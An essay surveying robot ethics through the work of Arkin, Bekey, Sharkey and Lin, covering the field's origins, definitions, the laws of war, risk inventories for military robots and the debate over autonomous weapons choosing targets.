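# Robot ethics in the work of Ronald Arkin, George Bekey, Noel Sharkey and Patrick Lin

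## Four researchers and the terms of their debate

Robot ethics, also called roboethics, is the study of the moral questions raised by building and using robots. Most of these questions concern human conduct, such as what a manufacturer may sell, what an officer may order, whether a nursing home should leave a resident alone with a machine, and who is responsible for the damage when something goes wrong. The field took shape in the first decade of the 2000s, as robots moved out of factories and into homes, hospitals and war. Ronald Arkin, George Bekey, Noel Sharkey and Patrick Lin appear repeatedly in its early literature. Arkin and Bekey were American roboticists who had worked in robotics for many years before they took up the subject, Sharkey was a computer scientist in Britain, and Lin was a young philosopher in California. They read one another's work closely and in some cases worked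 together, but they disagreed sharply about weapons.

### How the field got its name

The word "roboethics" comes from Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist at the Scuola di Robotica in Genoa. A timeline in his lecture slides (Veruggio, 2015) dates the definition of the term to 2002, while *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010) dates its first official use to 2004. Both dates can be right if he defined the word two years before he presented it at a conference. That conference, the first international symposium on roboethics, met on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Villa Nobel in Sanremo, according to Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004).

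In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) wrote that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only under the pressure of troubling events. He called the meeting because he wanted roboticists to start sooner. Not all the participants shared his urgency. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui sorted them into people who regarded their work as purely technical and saw no moral responsibility in it, people who asked whether robots would respect existing social conventions, and people who worried about longer-term matters such as the gap between rich and poor countries.

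Institutions soon took up robot ethics. In February 2004, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a declaration that future robots would be partners to human beings and contribute to a peaceful society. That same year, the robotics society of the IEEE, the international body of electrical engineers, set up a technical committee on robot ethics, with Arkin as a founding co-chair. Bekey also took part in the society's work on the subject. A European research network then paid for a longer workshop, held in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The workshop led to the *Roboethics Roadmap*, a survey of the field's open questions. More than 50 scientists and scholars contributed to the survey, according to Veruggio and Operto (2010) in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*.

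In that 2010 interview, Veruggio insisted that roboethics is the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, not an "ethical chip" in the hardware. The attempt to build machines that themselves take moral considerations into account when they act is called machine ethics. For example, whether a hospital should buy a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine is a question in robot ethics, while writing the software that determines how hard the robot should press a patient who refuses is machine ethics.

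The philosopher Rafael Capurro drew the same distinction between thinking ethically about robots and trying to make robots think ethically. In *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), he observed that people in the debate sometimes blur it or leave it implicit. Some do so deliberately, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in 2006 that a good robot ethics should deal at once with the rules inside robots, the conduct of their makers and users, and the way people treat robots. The two projects also overlap in practice, since somebody has to decide whether a robot with moral software should exist at all. Arkin has worked on both, as a founding co-chair of the IEEE committee on robot ethics and as the designer of an "ethical governor", a software component meant to block unlawful uses of force.

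### The four

Ronald Arkin told Robohub that he started out as a chemist, with two degrees in the subject. He took a doctorate in computer science at the University of Massachusetts in 1987, joined the Georgia Institute of Technology that year, and directed its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2022. Georgia Tech's *Ronald Arkin* now lists him as Regents' Professor Emeritus. Robotics students know him for the textbook *Behavior-Based Robotics* (1998), and most other people for *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The US Army Research Office funded the work behind the second book, as Arkin (2008) acknowledged in *Governing lethal behavior*. He also spent almost a decade helping Sony develop its robot dog AIBO and its small humanoid QRIO. Arkin hypothesizes that robots will eventually be able to behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers now do. In 2017 he thought the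 necessary software was probably still a decade or two from the battlefield.

George Bekey (1928–2024) belonged to an earlier generation. His doctoral thesis in electrical engineering, at the University of California, Los Angeles, was on mathematical models of human operators, such as a pilot moving the control stick in response to what he sees. He developed a computer at an aerospace company to simulate the flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile. He taught at the University of Southern California from 1962, founded its robotics laboratory, and taught part-time at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) after retiring. He died on 17 October 2024, according to the tribute by Ballon and Yortsos. His main book is *Autonomous Robots* (2005), and he and Arkin edited *Robot Colonies* in 1997. Bekey accepted that countries need armed forces, and he had taken Defense Department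 money for his laboratory, but he grew "increasingly uncomfortable" with military robots, as he said in an interview in *Robots and Ethics*. He expected robots to bring unforeseen ethical conflicts, which engineers would mostly patch after they arose.

Noel Sharkey began in psychology, with a doctorate from the University of Exeter, and is now emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. British television viewers know him as a judge on *Robot Wars*, a contest between home-built fighting machines. In August 2007 he published an article in *The Guardian* titled *Robot Wars are a Reality*, which he followed with a series of papers for computer scientists and defence specialists, including *Grounds for Discrimination* (2008). He later wrote with Amanda Sharkey, also a Sheffield computer scientist, about robots that look after children and older people.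 Sharkey holds that robots cannot reliably tell a civilian from a fighter and that people should not hand the decision to kill to a machine, and he became a leading figure in the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. He sees uses for robots in care but objects to letting them replace human company.

Patrick Lin has a doctorate in philosophy from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and is a professor at Cal Poly, where he directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. It began as the Nanoethics Group, since Lin worked on the ethics of nanotechnology before he turned to robots. Bekey read a news item about him and got in touch, and the two wrote a funding proposal, which the US Office of Naval Research accepted. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, December 2008), the long report that resulted, surveys the risks of such machines and possible ways to program them.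 Lin went on to edit the collection *Robot Ethics* (2012) and to write about the crash decisions of self-driving cars. He generally thinks people should work out the ethical problems of a technology early, before an accident or a public backlash forces them to. The Navy report states that the aim is to guide research and not to obstruct it.

Keith Abney, that report's third author, is a philosopher at Cal Poly who regularly writes with Lin and Bekey. He also edited *Robot Ethics* with them, so work credited to "Lin and colleagues" is usually partly his.

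The armed services directly funded research on the ethics of military robots by three of the four, Arkin, Lin and Bekey. This funding is relevant when reading their work, but it is little evidence of bias by itself, since the same Navy report criticises a 2007 Defense Department planning document for discussing the future of military robots without using the word "ethics".

### What counts as a robot

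Lin, Bekey and Abney found no agreed definition of a robot, and the robotics societies they consulted offered none for general use. The three settled on a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, a definition that goes back to Bekey. Each part of it rules out some devices. A sensor that drifts on the wind and releases its load when a switch trips has no power of its own. A laptop takes its instructions from a keyboard and exerts no real force on the world. A coffee machine does not think, and neither does a remote-controlled toy car, because the child holding the control makes all its decisions.

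"Thinks" is the awkward word. Lin and colleagues meant more than processing data. The machine must make enough decisions without an outside controller to appear to deliberate, whether or not it actually thinks. Bekey said that he kept the word vague on purpose, to cover everything from a simple yes-or-no choice to something like human intelligence. He added that a machine can be a robot in some of its functions and not in others. The Predator, a US Air Force drone, was a robot when it navigated or landed by itself, but not when it was used as a weapon, so long as a person decided when to fire.

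The definitions differ on borderline cases. The Navy report excludes cruise missiles, torpedoes and ordinary mines on the ground that they do not think, although it leaves room for a future "smart" mine that picks its targets. Arkin, in a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), counted cruise missiles and mines as robotic by most definitions, because they sense their surroundings and act on them with lethal force. The classification matters because, if mines are robots, armies have long used robots that kill without a person's approval, and the question is what changes when the machines improve; otherwise, autonomous weapons look much newer.

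### What autonomy means

In philosophy, an autonomous being governs itself. It has free will, or something close to it, and can be held morally responsible for its choices. Roboticists mean much less by the word. Lin and colleagues define a machine as autonomous if, once switched on, it can operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, in at least some areas of its work. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a flat meets this definition.

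To meet the objection that a robot running a program is under its programmer's control, Lin and colleagues stipulated that the programmer does not count as an external controller. A robot can therefore be autonomous in their sense even if its program and circumstances fully determine its behaviour. They also considered a more technical measure, the time a system can run before it must check back with a human. On that measure a landmine has infinite autonomy, since it never checks back once armed. They thought the measure unhelpful for ethics, where the trouble comes from machines that make choices nobody anticipated.

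Arkin expressly sets aside the philosophical meaning of autonomy. He wrote in 2017 that robots with moral agency and free will do not exist and will not for quite some time, if ever. To a roboticist, he wrote, autonomy "simply involves the delegation of decision-making" to a machine that a human has programmed. He adopted a definition of lethal autonomy as the ability to attack a target without a person starting or confirming the attack. Even then, a commander sets the mission, as he would for a soldier. An autonomous weapon is therefore one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

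Veruggio distrusted all such borrowed words. He suggested adding an asterisk when they apply to machines, so that a robot would have "intelligence*". The notation did not catch on, but his caution is sound, and it applies at least as well to "autonomy".

### The rules that soldiers already follow

Following much of the argument about military robots requires some knowledge of the laws of war. These laws, also called international humanitarian law, rest mainly on the Geneva and Hague Conventions and on long custom. The just-war tradition, the moral thought behind them, separates the decision to go to war from conduct in the fighting. A soldier who took part in the massacre of villagers at My Lai committed a war crime whether or not the Vietnam War was just. Conduct in the fighting matters most for robots, since nobody proposes to let them decide whether to go to war.

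**Distinction**, which Arkin and the Navy report call discrimination, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. A soldier may shoot at an enemy rifleman but not at the baker who lives across the road from the barracks. If the baker picks up a gun and joins the fighting, he loses this protection for as long as he takes part.

**Proportionality** applies when an attack on a lawful target will also hurt civilians. It forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If one sniper fires from the roof of an apartment block full of families, the sniper is a lawful target, but a bomb that brings down the whole block would kill dozens of people to stop a single shooter.

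**Military necessity** limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires, and it does not permit breaking the other rules. A commander may use artillery to drive enemy troops off a hillside, but not a nuclear weapon that destroys all life for miles around. Lin and colleagues give this example under proportionality, a term they use broadly to cover any force beyond what the goal demands, whether or not civilians are nearby.

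These rules do not make every civilian death a crime. The Navy report explains why with the doctrine of double effect, an old principle of moral philosophy that permits causing a foreseen harm if one does not intend it, does not use it as a means, and has a good enough reason to accept it. An air force may therefore bomb a military base even though cooks and cleaners work there, but it should choose an hour when few of them are present. The philosopher Michael Walzer thought this too lenient and added a requirement that soldiers actively reduce the danger to civilians even at some risk to themselves, for instance by moving closer to a target to be surer of hitting it. Arkin adopted Walzer's stricter version for his robots, though Lin and colleagues point out that Walzer left unclear how much extra risk it demands.

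**Rules of engagement** are a military's orders about when its forces may or must use force on a particular mission. They are often stricter than the laws of war, and they cannot permit anything those laws forbid. For example, a peacekeeping patrol may have orders to fire only if someone fires on it first, although in open war the law would let the same soldiers attack enemy troops on sight.

Enemy soldiers who are wounded or surrendering may not be attacked. If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, his opponents must stop shooting at him; they may take him prisoner, disarm him and question him, but not beat or starve him. The same applies to a soldier who lies unconscious from a shell wound. But a wounded man who keeps firing is still a lawful target, because the protection depends on what a person is doing and able to do at that moment, which can't be judged from his uniform alone.

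## Listing what can go wrong

Lin and Bekey's best-known joint work is a set of three inventories of what could go wrong with robots, produced with Abney. The 2008 Navy report covers military robots, chiefly armed ones. *Robot ethics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2011), an eight-page article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the subject beyond the armed forces. Bekey's chapter "Current Trends in Robotics: Technology and Ethics", in their 2012 collection *Robot Ethics*, goes through the field by the kind of work robots do.

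### Twenty-four problems with military robots

The Navy report lists 24 problems in six groups. Lin and colleagues credited Arkin for his discussions of many of them and cited Sharkey for several others. They warned that new problems would emerge as armies used robots more widely.

| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Legal | Who is responsible for harm; robots that refuse orders; whether soldiers consent to the risk of working near robots |
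| Just war | Who or what decides to attack; easier entry into war; vague or conflicting rules |
| Technical | Telling fighters from civilians; faults that appear only in use; robots running amok; unauthorized overrides; rival ethical theories; coordination between robots |
| Human-robot | Trust within a squad; self-defence; the goodwill of local people; sex robots for troops |
| Societal | Enemy counter-tactics; proliferation; a space race; dependence on technology; policing and privacy |
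| Other and future | Armed forces using ethicists as cover; robot rights; whether to halt research as a precaution |

Some entries are brief because the same report has chapters on moral theory, legal responsibility and acceptable risk. Other entries deserve more than the paragraph or two they get.

Capture may be the hardest technical problem to design around. Earlier weapons needed a human operator, who was their weak point, but an autonomous robot has no operator to stop. If an enemy captures one and reprograms it, its former owners face a durable machine built to be hard to defeat. An off switch is the obvious safeguard, but an enemy might learn to use it too. Lin and colleagues thought hacking was possible in the near term, but that robots that manufacture other robots, or escape their programmed morality by evolving, were a long way off.

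In their entry on self-defence, Lin and colleagues disagreed with Arkin, who had suggested that a robot can hold its fire where a soldier would shoot, because it has no instinct to survive. They doubted that an army would accept this for a machine costing from $100,000 to millions of dollars. Should the robot do nothing while a civilian tries to destroy it? They also pointed out that a passive robot is easier to capture intact, and concluded that some compromise might be necessary. Cost is a weak reason to let a robot defend itself, since an army can buy another, but the risk of capture is a better one because a captured robot may later kill people.

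Robots with cameras in a squad could record war crimes and so discourage them, but soldiers who know that a machine is watching may trust one another less. Lin and colleagues accepted that soldiers should not help each other cover up crimes, but they worried that a soldier who is unsure of the orders or the facts might withhold help that a comrade legitimately needs.

The last group includes a warning from Sharkey that a defence organisation could point to the ethicists working on its robots as a reason to carry on, without doing anything about the risks. Since the Navy was paying for the list, the warning applied to the people writing it. They replied that this would be easy to spot, because outsiders could look at how much money went to ethics research and whether the military followed the advice. They admitted that by then it might be too late for the people harmed. But they also complain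 in their conclusions that secrecy probably surrounds much of the work on military robots, which weakens their reply, since outsiders cannot check whether an army has followed advice about a machine they have never heard of.

### A robot that refuses an order

The entry on refused orders describes a commander who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors see through walls and detect many children inside. It is programmed to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses. Lin and colleagues asked whether the army should defer to the robot, which may have better information about the house, or to the officer, whose order is legitimate as far as he knows. They also asked who would be responsible for what happened next. They thought an army that lets robots refuse orders might, "for better or worse", end up giving human soldiers more room to refuse too.

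Bekey told the same story in his 2010 interview. He said that with the computers of the time, the conflicting instructions would most likely lock up the robot's computer, and the robot would freeze. This spares the children, but only by accident, and it leaves an armed robot standing outside an enemy house. A programmer can prevent the freeze by deciding in advance which instruction takes priority, but then people have settled the dilemma, perhaps years before the robot reaches the house.

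Much of the conflict arises because the officer doesn't know about the children, and a robot with a working radio can tell him. He can then cancel the order or wait for the insurgents to leave. If the radio fails, the conflict remains, and refusing is usually the safer default, because the children's deaths would be irreversible and the army can often attack the house later.

The case is harder if the officer hears about the children and still insists. He may know that the people inside are about to set off a bomb in a crowded market, or he may be giving an unlawful order, which a good soldier would refuse. Better sensors would not help the robot tell which, because the facts it lacks are not in the house. An enemy could also exploit the robot's caution by keeping children in every building he wanted to protect, or by playing recordings of their voices if the robot relied on sound. These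 problems do not show that robots should always obey, but the value of letting them refuse depends on how good their information is, and Lin and colleagues gave the robot in this example unusually good information.

### Whether robots make war easier to start

Asaro and others have worried that robots would tempt governments into war. A government that risks machines instead of soldiers has fewer deaths to justify to voters, so it may fight where it would otherwise have negotiated. Lin and colleagues granted that it makes some sense to want war to be terrible, since that deters governments from choosing it.

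Lin and colleagues answered this worry by drawing out what it seems to imply. If it is wrong to do anything that makes war more palatable, then it is wrong to improve battlefield medicine, reduce casualties among one's own troops, or look for ways to win more quickly. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that armies should fight with primitive weapons and no armour, so that nobody would go to war except as a last resort. They called this position "counterintuitive at best and dangerously foolish at worst". They added that other nations would probably keep their robots, so the United States would be at a disadvantage if it gave up its own.

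This defeats a blanket objection to everything that makes war easier, but a critic doesn't need to object so broadly and can welcome field hospitals while still insisting on counting the additional wars that robots might cause. Robots also change the decision to fight more than hospitals do. A government that sends soldiers expects some to die however good the surgeons are, whereas one with a fully robotic force might expect to lose nobody.

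Whether robots would save lives overall depends partly on how much they raise the chance of war. Suppose that a war fought by soldiers would kill *S* of a country's own troops and *C* other people, and that the chance of the war is *p*. The expected number of deaths is *p*(*S* + *C*). If robots spare the troops but raise the chance of war to *q*, the expected number is *qC*. Robots then increase expected deaths if *q*/*p* is greater than 1 + *S*/*C*. If the war would kill 1,000 troops and 10,000 other people, the threshold is 1.1, so robots would increase expected deaths if they raised the chance of war from 10% to more than 11%.

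The result is very different if Arkin is right that robots could fight more carefully than people. Robots that halved the other deaths, to 5,000, would save lives on balance as long as the chance of war stayed below 22%. The calculation also counts every additional war as a loss, although some might be fought to stop a massacre. Whether the objection is right therefore depends on how much more willing robots make governments to go to war and on how well the robots behave. These are questions of fact that the comparison with medicine and armour cannot settle.

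Although the point about other nations is a good reason not to disarm alone, a danger that every country shares is still a danger, and countries can sometimes agree to limit a weapon together. Lin and colleagues came close to this view in their entry on proliferation. They considered the argument that the United States should develop the robots first because it holds the moral high ground, but observed that every nation thinks of itself as moral. They thought a solution would probably require new treaties.

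Their entry on counter-tactics also casts doubt on the idea that robots would make war less risky for the side that uses them. An enemy who cannot beat the robots may turn to more desperate methods, such as seeking nuclear or biological weapons, which may harm the public as well as the armed forces. A government could therefore start a war because it looked free of risk and discover the harm only afterwards. This strengthens the original worry that robots would make governments more willing to go to war, because the harm deters a government only if it foresees it.

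### From armed robots to all robots

The 2011 paper replaced the six groups with three. In *Robot Ethics: A Crash Course*, a short preview of the paper, Lin (2011) listed them as safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact, and said that the survey covered robots "from security to sex". Most of the military problems fit the new groups. Hacking belongs under safety and errors, a refused order under law and ethics, and the loss of trust in a squad under social impact. The new groups also work for a surgical robot or a toy, for which a group of just-war problems would be useless.

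However, the categories overlap. If a security robot mistakes a running child for an intruder and injures her, the robot has made an error, somebody may be liable, and the neighbours may no longer want such robots on their street. A reader who treats this only as a safety problem will look for a better sensor and may overlook the neighbours' objections. The three headings are most useful as questions to ask about every robot: can it fail, who is responsible for it and under what rules, and how will it change the lives of the people around it?

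Bekey divided the subject in another way. His chapter in *Robot Ethics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2012) begins with factory robots as coworkers, then covers robots in healthcare, surgery and rehabilitation; humanoids as "co-inhabitants"; socially interactive robots; and finally military robots. He organized it around the people who will encounter the robots. He had given his own opinions on most of these fields in the 2010 interview, and they are more definite than those in the joint surveys.

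Bekey recalled that companies put fences and other barriers around industrial robots only after one malfunctioned in Japan and killed a worker. He compared this with the common American belief that a town installs a traffic light only after a car has killed a child at the crossing. Fences work well for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but they are of little use for a robot coworker, which works beside people.

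Bekey also expected robots to take over much manual labour. One example was a machine for filling cars with petrol, which an American oil company had tested some ten years earlier. It read a bar code on the windscreen to find the fuel cap, filled the tank and charged the driver's credit card. The company dropped it after some months, though Bekey still thought it a good idea. He thought robots would inevitably displace workers, whatever labour groups said, and that these workers would need retraining for more skilled jobs. He did not say who should pay for the retraining, or what would happen if robots came to do the skilled jobs too.

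He thought people were paying too little attention to healthcare. He and his colleagues had applied for money to study the ethics of rehabilitation robots with Maja Matarić, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, using real machines and patients from her laboratory. He also raised questions about robots in the home. A robot might mistake a parent's physical punishment of a child for an attack and hurt the parent while intervening. A robot forbidden ever to injure a human being could not defend its owner against a violent burglar. He wondered what a household robot would do to protect its own power supply when the electricity failed, and whether two robots built for different jobs might conflict because they understood the same command differently.

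Bekey thought robots could display "functional" emotions, behaving as if angry or sad without the bodily processes behind such behaviour in people. An angry robot might raise its voice, move in an agitated way and refuse some commands. He also believed in functional morality, a machine's own capacity to assess and respond to moral considerations. He predicted that people would come to expect it of machines and might one day use it as a standard for judging one another.

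Bekey based his view of robot rights on the attachments people form to robots. He mentioned stories of American soldiers in Iraq who were so upset by the loss of a PackBot, a small military robot, that they insisted on a ceremony for it. He expected people to grant robots some rights spontaneously, out of affection, long before any robot demanded them. According to Canning and Dabringer in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", already raised the question of whether people were exploiting the machines. Bekey's prediction is plausible, but affection is an unreliable way to decide which machines deserve protection, because it depends heavily on a robot's face and voice, which a manufacturer can design.

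In 2010 Bekey compared robots with the personal computers of the 1980s. He expected robots to be everywhere within 10 to 20 years, and people to think of them much as they think of a coffee maker. When he discussed robots approaching human intelligence, he was looking 20, 30 or 40 years ahead. He said nobody would be able to predict everything such robots might do wrong, any more than Microsoft can predict every fault in a new operating system.

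### A humanoid that does the housework

The lists are easier to judge against a particular example, such as a hypothetical humanoid robot of the kind on sale for housework in 2026. It walks around a family's home, finds its way with cameras and stays connected to the internet. When it cannot do a chore, an employee of the manufacturer can steer it from an office.

The Navy list was written for war, but it covers many of this robot's dangers. The robot may fall on a toddler because of a fault that no laboratory test revealed. A hacker may seize control of it. If it scalds a guest, the family, the manufacturer and the remote worker may all blame one another. The entry on unauthorized overrides concerns a rogue officer who takes control of a weapon, but it applies equally to an employee who steers the robot into a bedroom out of curiosity. The robot may also refuse an order, as when a teenager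 tells it to bring him his father's whisky.

Lin and colleagues also listed privacy, but they had in mind illegal surveillance by networked robots in public life, and they asked what consent the public should give. In this house, the camera is part of a product the family bought. The buyer has presumably accepted the manufacturer's terms, but the children, the babysitter and visiting neighbours haven't agreed to anything. Family members may also want different things from the robot. For example, a mother may like the idea of asking it what her son did all afternoon, but her son may not.

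The inventory misses the remote worker for a more basic reason, which is how Bekey defines a robot. His definition rules out a remote-controlled toy car, and the humanoid is closer to that while the employee is steering it. Yet a stranger in another city or country is now washing the family's dishes and watching through a camera. An inventory of autonomous machines can easily leave out serious questions about this arrangement, such as how much the company pays the worker and whether the family knows when he is watching.

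The 2012 book covers some risks that the military list leaves out. *Robot Ethics*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a chapter by Matthias Scheutz on people who grow attached to robots that feel nothing in return. Scheutz warned that a company could use this attachment to have the robot persuade its owner to buy products. The review also reports that the law professor Ryan Calo discussed hackers who might use household robots to spy on people's private lives. Wullenkord and Eyssel's later review of human-robot interaction, *Societal and Ethical Issues in HRI* (2020), widened the subject further to include how people behave towards robots and the ethics of experiments that researchers run with them.

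### What a list leaves undecided

A list like the Navy report's is good at preventing oversights. An engineer can go through its 24 entries in an afternoon and will probably think of something he would have missed. But the layout gives a space race the same standing as the killing of civilians. The collection's editors likewise invited readers to start with whichever paper interested them most, in an introduction that Stanford CIS (2011), the university's Center for Internet and Society, published in advance. This is sensible advice for readers, but an engineer with a limited budget has to know which danger to deal with first.

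Lin and colleagues had some of the means to rank the problems. Their chapter on acceptable risk names seriousness and probability among the things to consider, but they did not score the 24 entries by either. That would have been difficult, since nobody had reliable figures for most of them. Even rough labels would have helped, and they sometimes gave one in passing, as when they called hacking a near-term possibility. They also judged that most of the problems were not imminent enough to justify halting research, and that people could study them while development continued. That judgement needed a ranking to support it, because it depends on which problems are both imminent and serious.

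A ranking would still leave out how the entries affect one another. An off switch protects an army from its own malfunctioning robot, but it also gives the enemy something to attack. A robot that defends itself is harder to capture, but more likely to shoot the wrong person. An engineer who fixes each problem separately may make another worse without noticing.

New machines can also change the rules that people use to judge them. Lin and colleagues gave a Second World War example in a footnote. Ships had long had a moral obligation to rescue survivors at sea, but submarines had little room for them and were exposed to attack on the surface. In 1942 the German navy issued the Laconia Order, which released its submarines from the obligation, and other nations soon did much the same. A robot that cannot take prisoners could similarly weaken the duty to accept a surrender. Someone checking the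 robot against the existing rules would record a violation, but the greater danger might be that armies drop the rule.

Lin and colleagues wrote that one of the most urgent problems, especially for anyone who thinks war robots are inevitable, is building a machine that can tell whom it may lawfully attack.

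## Deciding whether a robot may choose to kill

Arkin and Sharkey agreed that no robot of their time could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. Arkin thought engineers should work on the problem, because a robot that could tell them apart might kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do. Sharkey doubted that engineers would ever solve it, and thought a person should decide whether to kill even if they did. In 2010 the *Journal of Military Ethics* published Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* and Sharkey's *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* in the same issue.

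Arkin's argument has four steps:

1. Wars will continue, and armies will eventually use autonomous robots to fight them.
2. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and neither law nor training has stopped them.
3. Engineers could build robots that obey those laws better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.
4. Armies that used such robots would kill fewer civilians, so they might have a duty to use them.

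In a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin compared the duty with Human Rights Watch's position that armies have a moral obligation to use precision-guided bombs in cities. Lin and colleagues had gone about as far in 2008, when they wrote that once a robot could tell combatants from civilians as well as a human operator, the rules of just conduct in war might "permit or even demand" its use.

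Whether robots are inevitable matters little. If they would spare civilians, that is a reason to use them even if armies could do without them. If they would kill more civilians, their inevitability would be a reason to make them less dangerous, but hardly a reason to welcome them. Sharkey also denied that they are inevitable. The title of his main reply, *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), borrows the word "evitable", meaning avoidable, from an Isaac Asimov story. The rest of the dispute is about how soldiers behave and what robots could do.

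### The record of human soldiers

Arkin's main evidence is a mental health survey that the US Army conducted in Iraq in August and September 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, and was the first in its series to include questions on battlefield ethics. The torture figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and the others come from Arkin.

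| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 28% | 31% |

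About 10% of the troops said they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a noncombatant, and 17% thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels.

Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, reports that the acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. This is a fair point about torture, since the question asked only for an opinion, but the 10% were describing things they had done. The published figures also vary. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report that 13% of soldiers in the same survey had needlessly damaged property, and that only 44% would report a comrade for injuring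 or killing an innocent person, where Arkin's figure implies 55%.

A bigger difficulty is that Arkin's claim is mainly about killing, while the survey measured physical blows, property damage and attitudes. It cannot show how often soldiers at checkpoints wrongly shoot drivers, the kind of rate a robot would have to beat. Arkin also cited a 1975 study of Vietnam in which all the men who had been in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had taken part in or abetted the murder of noncombatants. Both studies show plenty of room for improvement in soldiers' conduct, but the second counts witnesses together with killers, so it gives no usable rate of wrongful killing either.

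That baseline can also change. In *Killing Made Easy*, a chapter in the collection that Lin, Abney and Bekey edited, Sharkey argued that armies should spend the money on ethical training and monitoring of their troops instead. Warner and colleagues tested such training in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. Unit leaders spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* with their soldiers. The share who reported having needlessly damaged property fell from 13.6% of 397 soldiers before the training to 5.0% of 421 about three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

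There was no untrained group for comparison, and some soldiers may have learned what to write on the form. Heavy combat was the best predictor of misconduct, so a quieter few months could also have lowered the figures. Still, this is a large change for an hour or so of discussion, and it counts against Arkin's conclusion that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war even after training. A fair test would compare the robot with well-trained soldiers under good officers.

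Arkin listed likely causes of war crimes, including revenge for dead comrades, inexperience, unclear orders and pressure for a high body count. A robot would not want revenge, but it would receive the same unclear orders. He also listed reasons why people kill civilians in war, from genocide to looting, and observed that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But some governments that might buy the robots do think this way. Soldiers ordered to massacre a village might refuse, whereas a regime could program robots to obey. Arkin's argument therefore works best for armies whose leaders want to obey the law but whose soldiers sometimes break it.

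### Why a robot might do better

Arkin gave six reasons for thinking that robots could eventually outperform soldiers. The first is that a robot does not need to protect itself. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a robot can wait before deciding whether the driver is a bomber or a father rushing a sick child to hospital, while a soldier has only a few seconds to decide and may die if he waits. Lin and colleagues questioned this reason, citing the cost of the machine and the risk of capture.

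Robots may also carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that sees through walls, and can combine reports from many sources much faster than a person. They feel no anger or fear, and they need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. Arkin cited the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case in which this habit may have contributed to the mistake. His last reason was that robots in a squad could deter war crimes by recording them.

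Some of these advantages are less certain than they look. A program can also be prone to scenario fulfilment, since a system trained mostly on examples of attacking aircraft will tend to label an ambiguous aircraft as an attacker. The lack of emotion has a drawback too. Arkin and Sharkey both cited the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only about 15 to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Sharkey acknowledged the sharp criticism of Marshall's methods, but thought other evidence supported the general point. After the Battle of Gettysburg, for example, 90% of the 27,574 muskets recovered from the field were still loaded. Arkin took such evidence as a sign that soldiers lack an "offensive spirit", while Sharkey took it as a sign that many people resist killing. If Sharkey is right, human emotions prevent deaths as well as cause them, and it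 is unfair to soldiers to count only their rage and panic when comparing them with robots.

Most of the advantages also do not require a robot that chooses its own targets. A remote-controlled robot has no life to protect, and its operator is somewhere safe. Radar that sees through walls can send its images to a person, and an unarmed robot can film war crimes.

Arkin's case for letting a robot choose to kill rests mostly on human emotion and the speed of battle. Drone crews have killed civilians by mistake or through abuse even though a person was directly in charge, and he thought that distance encourages "numbed killing", in which the operator loses the sense that the targets are people. He also thought that battles were becoming too fast for people to make sound decisions.

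Speed matters a great deal against incoming missiles. The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships, already fires without a person's approval, and Lin and colleagues thought this easier to justify because it is a last defence against an imminent threat. In most encounters with people, a robot has less reason to hurry. Arkin's best reason for trusting a robot is that it doesn't need to protect itself, but this also means it can hold its fire while it waits for a person to decide. That is a reason to leave the decision to a person, except where the radio fails or a delay would get somebody else killed.

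### Telling fighters from civilians

Sharkey thought robots lacked three things they would need to respect the principle of distinction: adequate senses, a definition of a civilian that a programmer could code, and common sense.

Sharkey wrote that a robot's cameras, lasers and heat sensors might show that something was a human being, but little else. Laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but he doubted they would be much use on moving people in battle, since British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. One of his examples was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

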